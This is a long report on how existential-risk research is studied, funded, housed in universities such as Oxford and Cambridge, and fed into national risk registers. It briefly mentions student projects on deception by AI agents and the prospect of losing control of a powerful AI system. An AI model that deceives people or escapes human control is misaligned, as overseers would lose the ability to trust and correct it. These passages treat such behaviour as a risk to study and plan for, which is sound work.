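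Research on asteroids and ecosystem collapse was also largely absent. Asteroids may get little attention because a large impact is very unlikely in the near future. The shortage of work on ecosystems is more surprising, given how likely serious damage is. Many ecologists study the subject but, as with nuclear war, few researchers ask how it could lead to a global catastrophe. The search found no studies of war between great powers as a possible cause of global catastrophe.

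Keyword searches also miss forum posts. This undercounts AI research the most, because much of the technical research appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, so AI's true share of the field's work is probably well above a quarter.

The United Nations has had almost the opposite emphasis. When Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson searched its digital library for existential hazards, 69 per cent of the mentions were about nuclear war. Researchers can build on decades of discussion when they brief diplomats on nuclear war, but may have to start with the basics on AI or engineered pandemics.

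These gaps need different remedies. If nobody has studied a subject, a funder has to pay for new research. If another discipline has studied it under another name, it may be enough to pay an ecologist or a nuclear-winter modeller to work out what their existing results imply for the worst cases. This is much cheaper, and a good agenda should include some funding for it.

### What 152 papers say about resilience

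*No Place to Hide?* began with a keyword search that returned 3,200 documents, of which only 75 remained after screening. Invited specialists in nuclear winter, volcanoes, cyberattacks and the collapse of societies then added another 77 from their own knowledge, just over half of the final 152 sources.

The review covers catastrophes that block sunlight, destroy infrastructure such as electricity grids, or spread disease. Good government, low inequality and a large industrial base seem to help against all of them. Some of the evidence comes from a cold period that began around the year 536, probably the nearest thing to a nuclear winter in recorded history. Societies tended to do better when more people took part in politics and local leaders could make decisions.

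COVID-19 provides more recent evidence. Islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere, according to the first author's summary. Yet islands generally scored worse on the Global Health Security Index, which rates how ready countries are for an epidemic. When researchers corrected the data and looked at non-islands separately, however, better-prepared countries had fewer excess deaths. Islands could close their borders, which mattered more for them than anything the index measured.

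The review is much weaker as a ranking of countries. It included a factor if a single paper linked it to resilience, and it ranked countries by how often sources named them or how well they fitted the factors. Australia came first, but this partly reflects which places researchers have studied. Many factors help in one catastrophe but hurt in another. A country with many factories could convert paper mills and breweries to make food without sunlight, but it would suffer more if a cyberattack shut down its computers. Small farms that use little fertiliser would keep going after such an attack, but they normally produce less food.

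In Live Science's *Where on Earth is safest from global catastrophe?*, David Denkenberger, director of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), says a useful next step would be to estimate how likely and severe each catastrophe is and how much each factor matters. These estimates would help a government decide what to fix first. They can't fully settle the order, though, because people may reasonably disagree about whether to prioritize protecting lives in a likelier disaster or a more severe one.

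### How a horizon scan works

Literature reviews can only cover subjects that someone has written about, so researchers use horizon scans to find new or overlooked dangers. In a horizon scan, a group of experts collects possible issues and votes on them. Conservation scientists have run a global scan every year since 2010. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* compares this approach with automated web searches. Software covers more material, but experts can report things that are not online yet or that have no established name.

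A typical scan has five steps:

1. **Collect candidates.** In *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators identifies world-leading legislation*, 18 experts each gathered up to five issues by asking colleagues and looking through news, reports, social media and recent papers. That allows for up to 90 candidates before the organisers merge duplicates.
2. **Score them anonymously.** Each expert rates every candidate alone, usually for importance and novelty. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with a famous one.
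3. **Share the results.** The experts see the average score, how widely opinions differ and the reasons people gave, as in the Delphi method.
4. **Discuss the disagreements.** Some will be about evidence, but others will be about what a word means.
5. **Score again.** The experts privately revise their scores, and the organisers publish the issues with the highest averages.

Discussion can change the result a lot without adding any evidence. Suppose ten experts give "AI in nuclear weapons systems" a score out of 100. Five choose 90 and five choose 30, for an average of 60. In discussion, they learn that those who chose 30 had imagined an AI with the power to launch missiles, which they thought no state would allow, while those who chose 90 meant software that helps officers interpret radar data. Once everyone uses the broader meaning, the low scorers raise their scores to 70 and the average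 becomes 80.

There is some evidence that structured expert judgement works. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* cites a review which found that an old Delphi study of health care had assessed 14 of 18 issues correctly. But those issues were ordinary developments that people could check afterwards. The article also warns that these methods can make expert opinion look more impartial than it is.

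### What two rankings from 2026 measure

In November 2026 the journal *One Earth* published a horizon scan of global catastrophic risks by 30 authors. They looked for emerging or neglected issues that could contribute to the death of a quarter of humanity, or to severe disruption of systems such as food and energy. Cremades (2026), one of the authors, listed the top 15 on social media:

1. AI in nuclear weapons systems
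2. States that lack the capacity to govern well
3. Failures that spread through the global food system and cause famine
4. People displaced by climate change while other crises are getting worse
5. Uncertainty about how much carbon the ocean will keep absorbing
6. A declining ability to work out collectively what is true
7. Surveillance states with much more powerful tools
8. AI in an arms race over bioengineering
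9. The collapse of truth in the age of AI
10. Collisions between objects in orbit
11. The collapse of trade after the loss of major hubs
12. Political radicalisation caused by ecological damage
13. Heat stress on a large scale
14. Autonomous weapons without enough oversight
15. Rapid warming after a sudden end to solar geoengineering

The ranking was meant to identify neglected contributors, so AI in nuclear weapons systems coming first does not mean that it is the most likely cause of a catastrophe. A well-known danger such as nuclear war itself could not have come first. The order also depends on how the issues were divided up. Numbers 6 and 9 are very similar, and merging them would have left room for another issue. Number 2 is a general weakness that makes many of the others worse, so it is hard to say what its ranking above number 11 means.

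The scan was done in 2024, and Cremades noted that several of the issues were already in the news by the time it was published. Anyone who wants early warning should therefore try to get the results before the journal article appears.

The other ranking comes from a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet*, which reported in October 2026 on 17 threats to health. For each threat, it estimated how many disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), or years of healthy life lost to death or illness, the world could avoid between 2025 and 2100. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that obesity came first, with a difference of 23.1 billion DALYs between the best and worst scenarios, followed by low education and income inequality. For comparison, the commission put the burden of COVID-19 at about half a billion DALYs.

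The commission treated two threats separately because it thought they could cause extinction: nuclear conflict followed by famine, and malicious use of AI, for example to create bioweapons. It considered both improbable, which Euronews' headline, *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (2026), omits.

A rough calculation shows why obesity can look worse than extinction on this measure. If eight billion people each lost 40 healthy years, extinction would amount to 320 billion DALYs. A 6 per cent chance of that, the median forecast of the experts in the 2022 tournament, comes to about 19 billion, still less than the figure for obesity. The superforecasters' 1 per cent gives only 3.2 billion. This calculation leaves out people who would have been born later, and including even a few future generations would reverse the order. It also leaves out the cost of reducing each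 threat.

Whether asteroids appear on a list of major risks depends on the rules for inclusion. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Rockström, Denton and colleagues, 2025) includes them among five of the biggest risks facing humanity, together with climate change, the collapse of biodiversity, weapons of mass destruction and AI in military decisions. The Lancet commission left asteroids out because a large impact is so unlikely this century. It also omitted mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because nobody has made them and it is too early to estimate the damage. Leaving out risks that nobody can quantify yet is sensible in a forecast of disease, but it would be a poor rule for a research agenda, since those risks may be the ones that most need study.

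### Four research agendas

Researchers have also drawn up lists of questions they think the field should answer. These four start from very different places:

| Agenda | What it asks | Who can answer | What an answer could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022) | How should the field set priorities, choose methods and avoid doing harm? | People in the field, and its critics | How research centres hire, publish and advise |
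| Global Priorities Institute | How much should the far future count, and how should we compare causes? | Philosophers and economists | How much to spend on existential risk at all |
| Food after a loss of sunlight | How could everyone eat if harvests failed for several years? | Agronomists, engineers, climate modellers | Food reserves, factory designs, trade agreements |
| Singapore Consensus on AI safety (2025) | How can developers assess AI systems, make them trustworthy and keep control of them? | Computer scientists | Whether and how to release an AI system |

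The *Seven Questions* by Lalitha Sundaram, Matthijs Maas and S. J. Beard are about the field itself, including its diversity and how it communicates. A new research centre could use them to check its plans, but they don't cover what a ministry should do about a particular danger. The Global Priorities Institute's agenda covers much of the same material as the section on spending above. No experiment can settle whether a future life counts as much as a present one, but the answer affects the value of everything else in the table.

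Research on food has gone furthest in turning a fear into practical problems. In 2015, Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce compared the costs of foods that need little or no sunlight, and in a second paper, with Seth Baum and others, they looked for ways to make the food system more resilient. Most later papers build on one of these two. Researchers have since studied protein from microbes, chemically synthesised food, edible leaves and the nutritional value of the resulting diets. They have also modelled trade and found that losing sunlight would damage food supplies considerably more than losing the infrastructure that farms depend on. The main weakness is that so few people do this work. Independent teams need to test the claims, preferably in countries where people grow and eat different crops.

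AI safety researchers can run experiments on existing systems, which isn't possible for nuclear winter. But their results may not apply to the next generation of systems, so a research agenda for AI needs regular updates, whereas a study of how crops respond to cold will still be useful in ten years.

A national funder could combine these approaches. Most of its money should go to questions like those about food, where an answer would change a decision within a few years. It should keep a smaller share for questions about values and methods, because a mistake there would affect all the other projects.

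### From one worry to several questions

The worry that we might starve after a huge volcanic eruption is too broad to research. A good way to narrow it is to propose a more specific question, write out two possible answers, and say what the government would do in each case. If it would do the same thing, the question can wait.

For a country far from the equator that imports its fuel, the worry might become these questions:

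| Question | Discipline | Method | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far would the harvest fall in each of the first three years? | Climate science and agronomy | Run crop models for eruptions of different sizes | How much grain to store |
| Would the ground freeze deeply enough to burst water pipes? | Civil engineering | Compare expected frost depth with the depth of the pipes | Whether to bury new pipes deeper |
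| How much fuel do farms need to feed the population? | Agricultural engineering | Measure fuel use per hectare for the main crops | How much diesel to store, or whether to make biodiesel |
| Which factories could produce food, and how quickly? | Chemical engineering | Draw up designs and convert one plant as a trial | Whether to pay factories to be ready |
| Which trading partners would keep exporting? | Economics and international relations | Study past export bans and model the trade network | Which agreements to negotiate now |
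| Would people accept rationing? | History and political science | Compare past shortages and run survey experiments | Who should run it, and under what law |

*No Place to Hide?* cites a study that found frost in a nuclear winter could damage most drinking-water systems north of 25 degrees latitude. That line runs through southern Florida, so most of the United States and all of Europe would be at risk.

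The answers can also affect each other. Imagine a country of 5 million people that needs 1.1 million tonnes of grain a year and normally grows twice as much. If an eruption cuts the harvest by 30 per cent, the country still has 1.54 million tonnes and needs no reserve. If the harvest falls by 60 per cent, it has 0.88 million tonnes, enough to feed four people in five. But if the harvest falls by 30 per cent and a diesel shortage then stops farmers from bringing in half of what remains, the country has 0.77 million tonnes, enough for seven people in ten. In that case the government should compare the cost of storing 330,000 tonnes of grain with the cost of storing the diesel.

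The same approach works for "AI in nuclear weapons systems", the top issue in the *One Earth* scan. Researchers could ask whether warning software makes officers worse at spotting false alarms. Psychologists could test this by showing trained staff simulated alarms with and without the software. In the fault tree above, officers missed 1 false alarm in 100, and the yearly risk of accidental war was 1 in 10,000. If the software raised the share they missed to 1 in 20, the risk would rise to 1 in 2,000. The software would then have to prevent four-fifths of false alarms to bring the risk back to its original level. To decide whether to use it, a defence ministry would need to know both how many false alarms the software prevents and what share of the rest officers miss.

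The experiment would not have to be very large. With 500 false alarms, the researchers would expect about 5 misses at the lower rate and 25 at the higher one, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. Making the test realistic would be harder, because officers who know an alarm may be a drill could behave differently in a real crisis.

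## How can universities house this research?

Testing whether warning software makes officers miss false alarms requires knowledge of psychology, software and nuclear forces. A large university employs experts on all of these, but in separate departments, each with its own rules for hiring and promotion. A few universities have created centres to bring such experts together. Two of these centres, both at Oxford, have closed since 2024, while Cambridge's has started a master's degree.

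### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) began in 2005 as a three-year project. The IT entrepreneur James Martin had given Oxford more than £70 million, the university's largest donation until then, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom and three other researchers. The Faculty of Philosophy housed them, although they also worked on neuroscience and emerging technology.

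The first researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) did not have to teach, but money was short. Sandberg (2024), who was one of them, recalls in the final report *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that they sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. For instance, a reinsurance company paid FHI £900,000 to collaborate on whether insurers' reliance on the same catastrophe models could cause a financial crisis.

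Even so, many of the ideas in this report came from FHI, including the upper limit on natural extinction risk and the correction for flawed arguments. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. Much larger donations followed, including £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff. By then it was larger than the faculty that housed it, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine history based largely on interviews with former staff.

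FHI left a large part of the £13.3 million unspent. The faculty had little capacity to process appointments, and in 2020 it froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. It occasionally lifted the freeze after negotiation, but researchers kept leaving. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

### Why did Oxford close it?

Former staff mostly blame the faculty. They calculated that getting one small grant into FHI's account, after both the funder and the university had approved it, took as much work as reading and writing 308 emails. During the first wave of COVID-19, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project at FHI and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A donor offered to fund the expansion, but it never happened because the university found the money too difficult to accept. Part of the difficulty was that Kulveit would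 have used it to hire outside software engineers.

But FHI was hard to work with. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator who became the first executive director of Cambridge's centre, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments, and once forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card, which left the faculty paying the monthly charges. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021. In his letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university.

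Oxford has said very little about closing FHI. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied with a short statement that it regularly reviews how to organise its research, had decided to close FHI and recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field". Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage FHI.

In January 2023, Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996 and apologised for it. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, then concluded that he did not hold racist views and let him return. Bostrom says the university told him the affair had nothing to do with FHI's closure. In the forum discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a contributor to an earlier review of FHI's position wrote that relations were "already highly dysfunctional" before the email came out. Another commenter sympathised with Oxford because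 some of FHI's work had come to look like activism. A third replied that social scientists routinely publish policy recommendations, many of them far more controversial.

The faculty's chair declined to be interviewed, so the belief among former staff that the faculty set out to stifle FHI is only one side's view. FHI's own failings are better established because its members admit them. Sandberg accepts that FHI invested too little in its relationship with the faculty, misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages, and kept an informal structure after growing too large for one. He also concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions is worth more than a very large grant, and the unspent millions support that conclusion.

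### The Global Priorities Institute and LSE

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in the same faculty in 2018 and seemed to have avoided FHI's mistakes. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how to do the most good, and they published in journals already respected in their disciplines. Thorstad's argument about the value of reducing risk and Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit paper both came partly or wholly from GPI staff. Ough calls GPI "more academically legible" than FHI and cites it as a comparable organisation that survived the faculty's bureaucracy.

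The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) nevertheless closed at the end of July 2025. Its own history gives no reason, so the closure is not evidence that conventional academic work fails to protect a centre. Such work may still have protected the careers of people who trained there, since GPI's predoctoral programme in economics placed 14 alumni at universities such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT, and they can continue without GPI.

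In 2026 the London School of Economics (LSE) announced a Global Priorities Research Group, which it describes as doing philosophical research to help people and institutions decide how to allocate resources. At least one person has moved there from the Global Priorities Institute (GPI). Andreas Mogensen, whom GPI's *Our team* page lists as a director, is organising a workshop at LSE on 16 and 17 December 2026. PhilEvents' *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research* lists Hilary Greaves, GPI's founding director, among the speakers. These links do not show that LSE took over GPI's funding or that the new group is GPI's official successor. Oxford has also continued its own workshop series, and PhilEvents lists the sixteenth for June 2026.

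### Cambridge, Chicago and Stanford

The astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. In November 2023 the university combined it with two AI centres in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. The institute is part of the School of Arts and Humanities but also employs computer scientists and robotics experts, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*.

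CSER launched a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience in 2025. The first class had about 30 students from 14 countries, with backgrounds ranging from mathematics to medicine. Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) reports that they were moving into finance, the civil service and think tanks. The first doctoral students are due to start in October 2027. The University of Cambridge will give each a principal supervisor and at least one adviser, and expects them to attend CSER's weekly work-in-progress seminar.

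The physicist Daniel Holz founded the Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) at the University of Chicago a few years after CSER. The lab teaches an undergraduate class called "Are we doomed?" and runs a ten-week summer fellowship, in which more than 100 students have taken part since 2022. Their projects have included the climate effects of nuclear winter and deception by AI agents. XLab plans to offer a degree eventually, and Holz hopes to create a new discipline.

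Stephen Luby, a public-health physician who co-founded the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, is helping to design a reactor that turns waste methane into protein for fish farms. If it becomes profitable, companies would build reactors that could also help to feed people in a famine. An engineering or medical school is well suited to such a project, but a philosophy faculty would struggle to judge it or to hire the people who could build it.

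### One faculty or several?

A centre inside one faculty has a clear line of authority and colleagues who know its subject. But Sandberg reports that at FHI, senior appointments were nearly impossible for anyone whose home discipline was not philosophy. As FHI hired more people from other fields, the philosophy faculty had less reason to value its work but still had to process its contracts and expenses.

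A centre that spans several faculties can hire more widely, but it may have no faculty that would defend it against closure. University College London's Institute of Advanced Studies, which worked across the humanities and social sciences, was due to close in July 2026 after 11 years. The Cheese Grater (2026), a student magazine, reported that the institute's members said they did not know why, though another publication attributed the closure to funding cuts.

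Cambridge's arrangement is a promising compromise. CSER keeps its own name and director, while a larger institute connects it to related centres and to a school with an established place in the university. It is too early to say whether this will protect CSER if donations fall.

Most centres study a single risk, such as nuclear war or climate change, which makes it easier to recruit specialists and judge their work. CSER's director, S. M. Amadae, prefers to study many risks together because they share effects. Holz does not want to separate AI from the other dangers it can worsen.

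A university with a good climate institute and a good public health department may not need another centre with experts on both. It could pay for one small group to study how the risks interact, and leave the specialists where they are.

### Degrees, fellowships and contracts

A degree gives a university a reason to keep a centre open, because the university has promised to teach enrolled students and may earn fees from them. Running a degree also takes a lot of staff time. The University of Cambridge says its master's includes at least 48 hours of seminars and 10 hours of individual supervision for each student. Supervising a class of 30 would therefore take 300 hours a year, in addition to seminars and marking.

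Fellowships are quicker to set up and easier to change. XLab can add a project on a new danger next summer without a university committee's approval for a new course. A new centre should probably start with a class and a few fellowships, then add a degree once it knows which skills employers want. It should be more cautious about a doctorate, because economics departments may still prefer to hire people with PhDs in economics rather than global risk, at least until more universities create posts in the new field.

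Contract length also matters. FHI gave most researchers contracts of two or three years and offered extensions to about 30 per cent of them. Sandberg defends this on the grounds that Oxford found it nearly impossible to dismiss anyone and FHI wanted to take chances on unusual people. But short contracts made the hiring freeze far more damaging. A centre with 30 researchers on three-year contracts might have ten contracts end each year. If it renews three of those ten and can't recruit, it will have nine researchers left after three years. With permanent posts, it would lose only those who chose to leave or retire.

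Permanent posts cost more, and a university may still be paying for one 30 years after creating it. A centre could make a few senior posts permanent, preferably including an experienced administrator's, and use shorter contracts for everyone else. It could also recruit academics on leave from other universities. According to *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt, GPI's second director, took leave from the University of Toronto to run it and planned to return in the autumn to teach.

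### What hiring and promotion rules reward

Suppose an agronomist can spend two years writing three papers on wheat yields, or working with an engineer and an economist on one report about feeding the country after a volcanic eruption. The report may change how much grain the government stores. But a promotion committee in agronomy is likely to credit the agronomist with only a third of it, and may not feel qualified to judge the engineering, so an ambitious agronomist will write the three wheat papers.

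Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued much-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. The field has no journal of its own, which makes it harder to produce such papers. In FHI's early years, its appointment panels included faculty members from outside the institute, so candidates' work had to make sense to them. Later, it was nearly impossible to hire people without a conventional academic background. Sandberg says this sometimes stopped FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups.

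These rules are useful because peer review catches mistakes, and a small field particularly needs outside checks. GPI showed that researchers can satisfy the rules and still work on the long-term future, but they will tend to choose the kinds of questions that journals already publish. For example, a top philosophy journal will publish an argument about how much future lives count, but there may be no top journal in any field that would publish a study of whether one country's water pipes would freeze.

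Universities could change this without lowering their standards. They could give each researcher a guaranteed place in a home department, include someone from every relevant discipline on the promotion panel, and ask outside experts to review important policy reports as carefully as they would journal articles. Researchers should get these terms in writing before they start, because the head of department may have changed by the time they apply for promotion.

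### Money from a few donors

Most of these centres have depended on a small group of philanthropists. From 2005 to 2016, FHI got 60 per cent of its funding from the Oxford Martin School, which James Martin had endowed. Open Philanthropy then became its most important funder. GPI started with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* page. Open Philanthropy later recommended two more grants, worth £2.4 million, for GPI's running costs.

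CSER has had a wider range of donors but has also relied on them for essential posts. Its early application for a large European research grant was highly ranked but unsuccessful. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risks and also funds XLab, awarded a grant to pay for the centre's director for five years. According to the grant summary in the institute's *University of Cambridge*, CSER could not have recruited a director without this money.

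Tallinn, who co-founded CSER, is also the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund has given out $141 million since 2019, including $34.33 million in 2025, according to figures compiled by Longterm Wiki. About 86 per cent of the 2025 money went to AI safety, which left less than $5 million for everything else. This gives young researchers a strong reason to choose AI over volcanoes, whatever the merits of the two subjects.

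Donors can affect a centre's independence even if they never interfere. Tallinn was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, and Longterm Wiki estimates that $27 billion to $76 billion of Anthropic wealth, at the company's February 2026 valuation, could eventually go to causes effective altruists support. Researchers who hope for some of this money may hesitate to criticise the company. Even the fullest outside account of FHI's closure appeared in a magazine funded by FHI's largest donor, a connection Ough discloses.

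Reliance on a few donors also makes a centre fragile. A centre with 20 staff could lose 12 posts if a donor who provides 60 per cent of its income leaves. If it had five equal donors and one left, it would lose four. Having several donors offers less protection if they belong to the same movement and might all lose money or interest together. In 2022, people at FHI and neighbouring charities had high hopes of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who planned to give heavily to longtermist causes. His business collapsed that autumn after defrauding its customers, and the scandal damaged the reputation of people and groups associated with him.

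Public and commercial funders can restrict researchers more than philanthropists do. The Future of Humanity Institute had the most freedom when it had unrestricted money from a foundation that shared its aims, and much less when it depended on insurers and research grants. The best protection is probably a mixture of sources, with the university paying for the permanent posts. A centre should also publish its donors' names and the size of their gifts, and have someone with no stake in those donors choose the outside reviewers of its work.

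### What to leave to other organisations

| Work | Usually best done in | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slow basic research, such as how crops respond to years of cold | A university | It has the specialists, and nobody needs the answer this month |
| Training people for several careers | A university | It can award degrees |
| Advice that a minister needs within weeks | A think tank | It can hire people and accept grants quickly |
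| Tests of unreleased AI models | An AI company or government laboratory | It can get access to the models |

FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left Oxford in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says the team left to escape the faculty's restrictions and has been very successful since. A think tank like this could also have hired Kulveit's software engineers. But think tanks usually have no permanent posts, so their staff may find it harder than professors would to publish work their donors dislike.

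AI safety is the clearest case of research that universities cannot do alone. An academic can test a commercial model through its public interface and can examine the inside of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Neither method shows how a company trained its best system or how an unreleased one behaves. Company researchers can study both, but their employer may control what they publish. A government laboratory can negotiate access without relying on the company for salaries, though it may have to keep some results secret.

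Universities can still use open models to develop tests that companies and governments can run on stronger ones. Universities also train many of the people who do this work elsewhere. Jan Leike, for example, worked at FHI before helping to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training AI models to behave as people want. He later led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic.

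Some organisations help academics avoid part of the university bureaucracy without giving up their posts. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit, gives university researchers operational and financial support. If a university takes six months to hire a programmer, a partner like this may be able to hire one sooner.

### Starting without a centre

An academic with no such centre nearby can start with a question that colleagues would recognise as part of their discipline. An ecologist could ask what existing models imply for the worst cases, and a philosopher could choose a problem from the Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024), which is still available although GPI has closed. The result should be publishable in an ordinary journal, so that it helps the author's career even if nobody else in the department is interested in existential risk.

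Researchers next need people who can criticise their work. The Oxford and London workshops on global priorities research invited applications from anyone, and CSER's researchers hold a conference on catastrophic risk in Cambridge. A researcher needs only one collaborator from another discipline to write a first joint paper.

Teaching is a cheap way to gauge local interest. A lecturer could run an optional class with guest speakers from several departments, then offer two or three of the best students a summer project. One possible source of funding is Coefficient Giving, which in December 2025 advertised fellowships, scholarships and support for career changes. Applying to an ordinary research council as well would make the project less dependent on one funder.

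Anyone who then wants to found a centre should negotiate with the university before accepting a large donation. They need to agree who can approve appointments and how quickly, who will do the administration, how the university will judge work that crosses disciplines, and what happens to staff if the money runs out or the director leaves. If the university won't commit on these points, it would be better to keep the group small or set it up outside the university.

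## What should a national government set up?

Research on existential risk changes little unless someone in government is required to act on it. Many governments already keep a national risk assessment, which ranks the likelihood and impact of the emergencies they prepare for. Improving this assessment costs little compared with creating a new institution, so that is a sensible place to start.

### How the UK ranks emergencies

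The UK's risk assessment is classified, but the government publishes a version for businesses, charities and local emergency planners. The latest version, the *National Risk Register 2026*, came out in July 2026 and covers 95 risks.

Each risk belongs to a department, which writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The department then estimates the chance of it happening at least once in the next five years. For malicious risks, such as cyber attacks, the period is two years, because these threats change faster. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials assess the harm in seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and outside experts challenge the results. Each risk gets one score from 1 to 5 for likelihood and another for harm,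 which determine its place on a grid.

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths, as one measure of impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 |

The bands for deaths come from the UK Government's *UK National Risk Register 2025* (2025). In the 2026 edition, a pandemic scores 5 (catastrophic) for impact and 4 for likelihood. A national power cut also scores 5 for impact but is much less likely. Officials raised the impact score for the loss of drinking water to 5 after finding that it would disrupt essential services far more than they had thought.

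The 2026 additions include interference in democracy and disruption to data infrastructure. The method works well for these emergencies, which a government expects to manage and recover from, but much less well for a catastrophe that might leave no government in place.

### What a score of 5 can hide

The UK health department's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* gives the 2025 figures for the register's pandemic scenario: half the population falls ill, 1.34 million people need hospital treatment and 840,000 die. This scores 5 for deaths, the same as an accident that kills 1,001 people. If a pathogen infected just as many people but killed 30 per cent of them, as smallpox did, more than 10 million would die and the score would still be 5.

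The upper limits of the first four bands rise fivefold each time, from 8 deaths to 40, 200 and 1,000. If the scale continued this way, the official pandemic scenario would score 9, and the death of everyone in the UK would score 11.

Suppose officials are comparing two events that each have a 10 per cent chance of happening within five years. One would kill 1,200 people and the other 1.2 million, so the expected deaths are 120 and 120,000. If deaths determine the impact scores, both events still belong in the same square of the grid.

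The grid can also rank a risk with fewer expected deaths above one with more. An event with a 30 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, while one with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing 30 million scores 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood. The first looks more urgent, but it has 300 expected deaths, compared with 30,000 for the second.

Officials can fairly reply that the register is a planning tool. They use it to prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power, and any disaster with more than 1,000 deaths would need a national response anyway. But a stockpile or hospital plan that is adequate for a disaster that kills 2,000 people may be useless for one that kills two million. Adding one column for expected deaths and another for deaths if the event happens would fix much of the problem without changing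 the grid.

### Risks that never reach the grid

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published earlier internal guidance that let officials exclude a scenario before scoring it if it had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next one to two years. Such a rule ignores the size of the loss. A 1 in 200,000 chance of 60 million deaths amounts to 300 expected deaths, 30 times as many as a 1 in 100 chance of 1,000 deaths.

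Human extinction as a whole would pass that test on most of the estimates given earlier. The superforecasters' median of 1 per cent by 2100 is about 0.06 per cent over five years, or roughly 44,000 expected deaths in a country of 69 million people. The register's pandemic has a 5 to 25 per cent chance of causing 840,000 deaths, or 42,000 to 210,000 expected deaths. So even on the more sceptical group's figure, extinction is close to the lower end of the range for one of the register's most serious risks. That figure is too uncertain to base a budget on, but it is a good reason to include at least one scenario of this kind.

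A poor choice of scenario can do as much damage as leaving a risk out. Before COVID-19, officials estimated that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people in the UK. About 211,000 had died by the time a peer recalled this estimate in the House of Lords (2023). The government already ranked a pandemic among its highest priorities, but it expected influenza. It now uses a broader scenario with several variations. The main version has 840,000 deaths, but the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, notes that this version assumes people do not change their behaviour and no attempt to slow the spread succeeds. The figure is therefore not a forecast of what would happen if the government responded well.

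AI has no square of its own on the grid. The government treats it as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem like climate change or antibiotic resistance, and analyses it separately. Departments must still consider how AI could worsen the emergencies on the grid, for example by making cyber attacks faster and cheaper. This approach suits risks that build up gradually, but a sudden loss of control over a powerful AI system would be an emergency, and a separate analysis of long-term trends is poorly suited to planning for one.

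The UK is not unusual. In a 2023 paper, the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson found few if any global catastrophic risks in five national risk assessments. Kevin Kohler's analysis of nine assessments had a similar result. Boyd and Wilson also varied the time horizon, discount rate, scenario and decision rule for a sample set of risks. Each could affect the ranking, but readers of a finished grid seldom see these choices.

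Boyd and Wilson recommend that governments agree on these assumptions with experts and an informed public before ranking any risks, and check that the list includes all the important ones. They propose an interactive tool that would let people change an assumption and see how the results change. They also show that a scatterplot with labelled axes makes it easier to see differences hidden by a coloured grid. A ministry could draw the scatterplot this week, but public consultation would take much longer and may not favour extreme risks, since most people rarely think about them. The main benefit of consultation would be that officials have to defend assumptions they now make in private.

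### What the United States put into law

The United States has gone further, at least in legislation. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, makes the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) jointly responsible for assessing the likelihood of global catastrophes, including human extinction, over a 30-year period. It also calls for a plan to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe, and an exercise to test the plan.

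A 30-year horizon suits these risks much better than a five-year one. But the Act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, so a permanent dictatorship would not count. The Act also gives no agency the power to make others spend money. The reference site PolicyRisk calls it "an assessment statute more than an operational-response" one.

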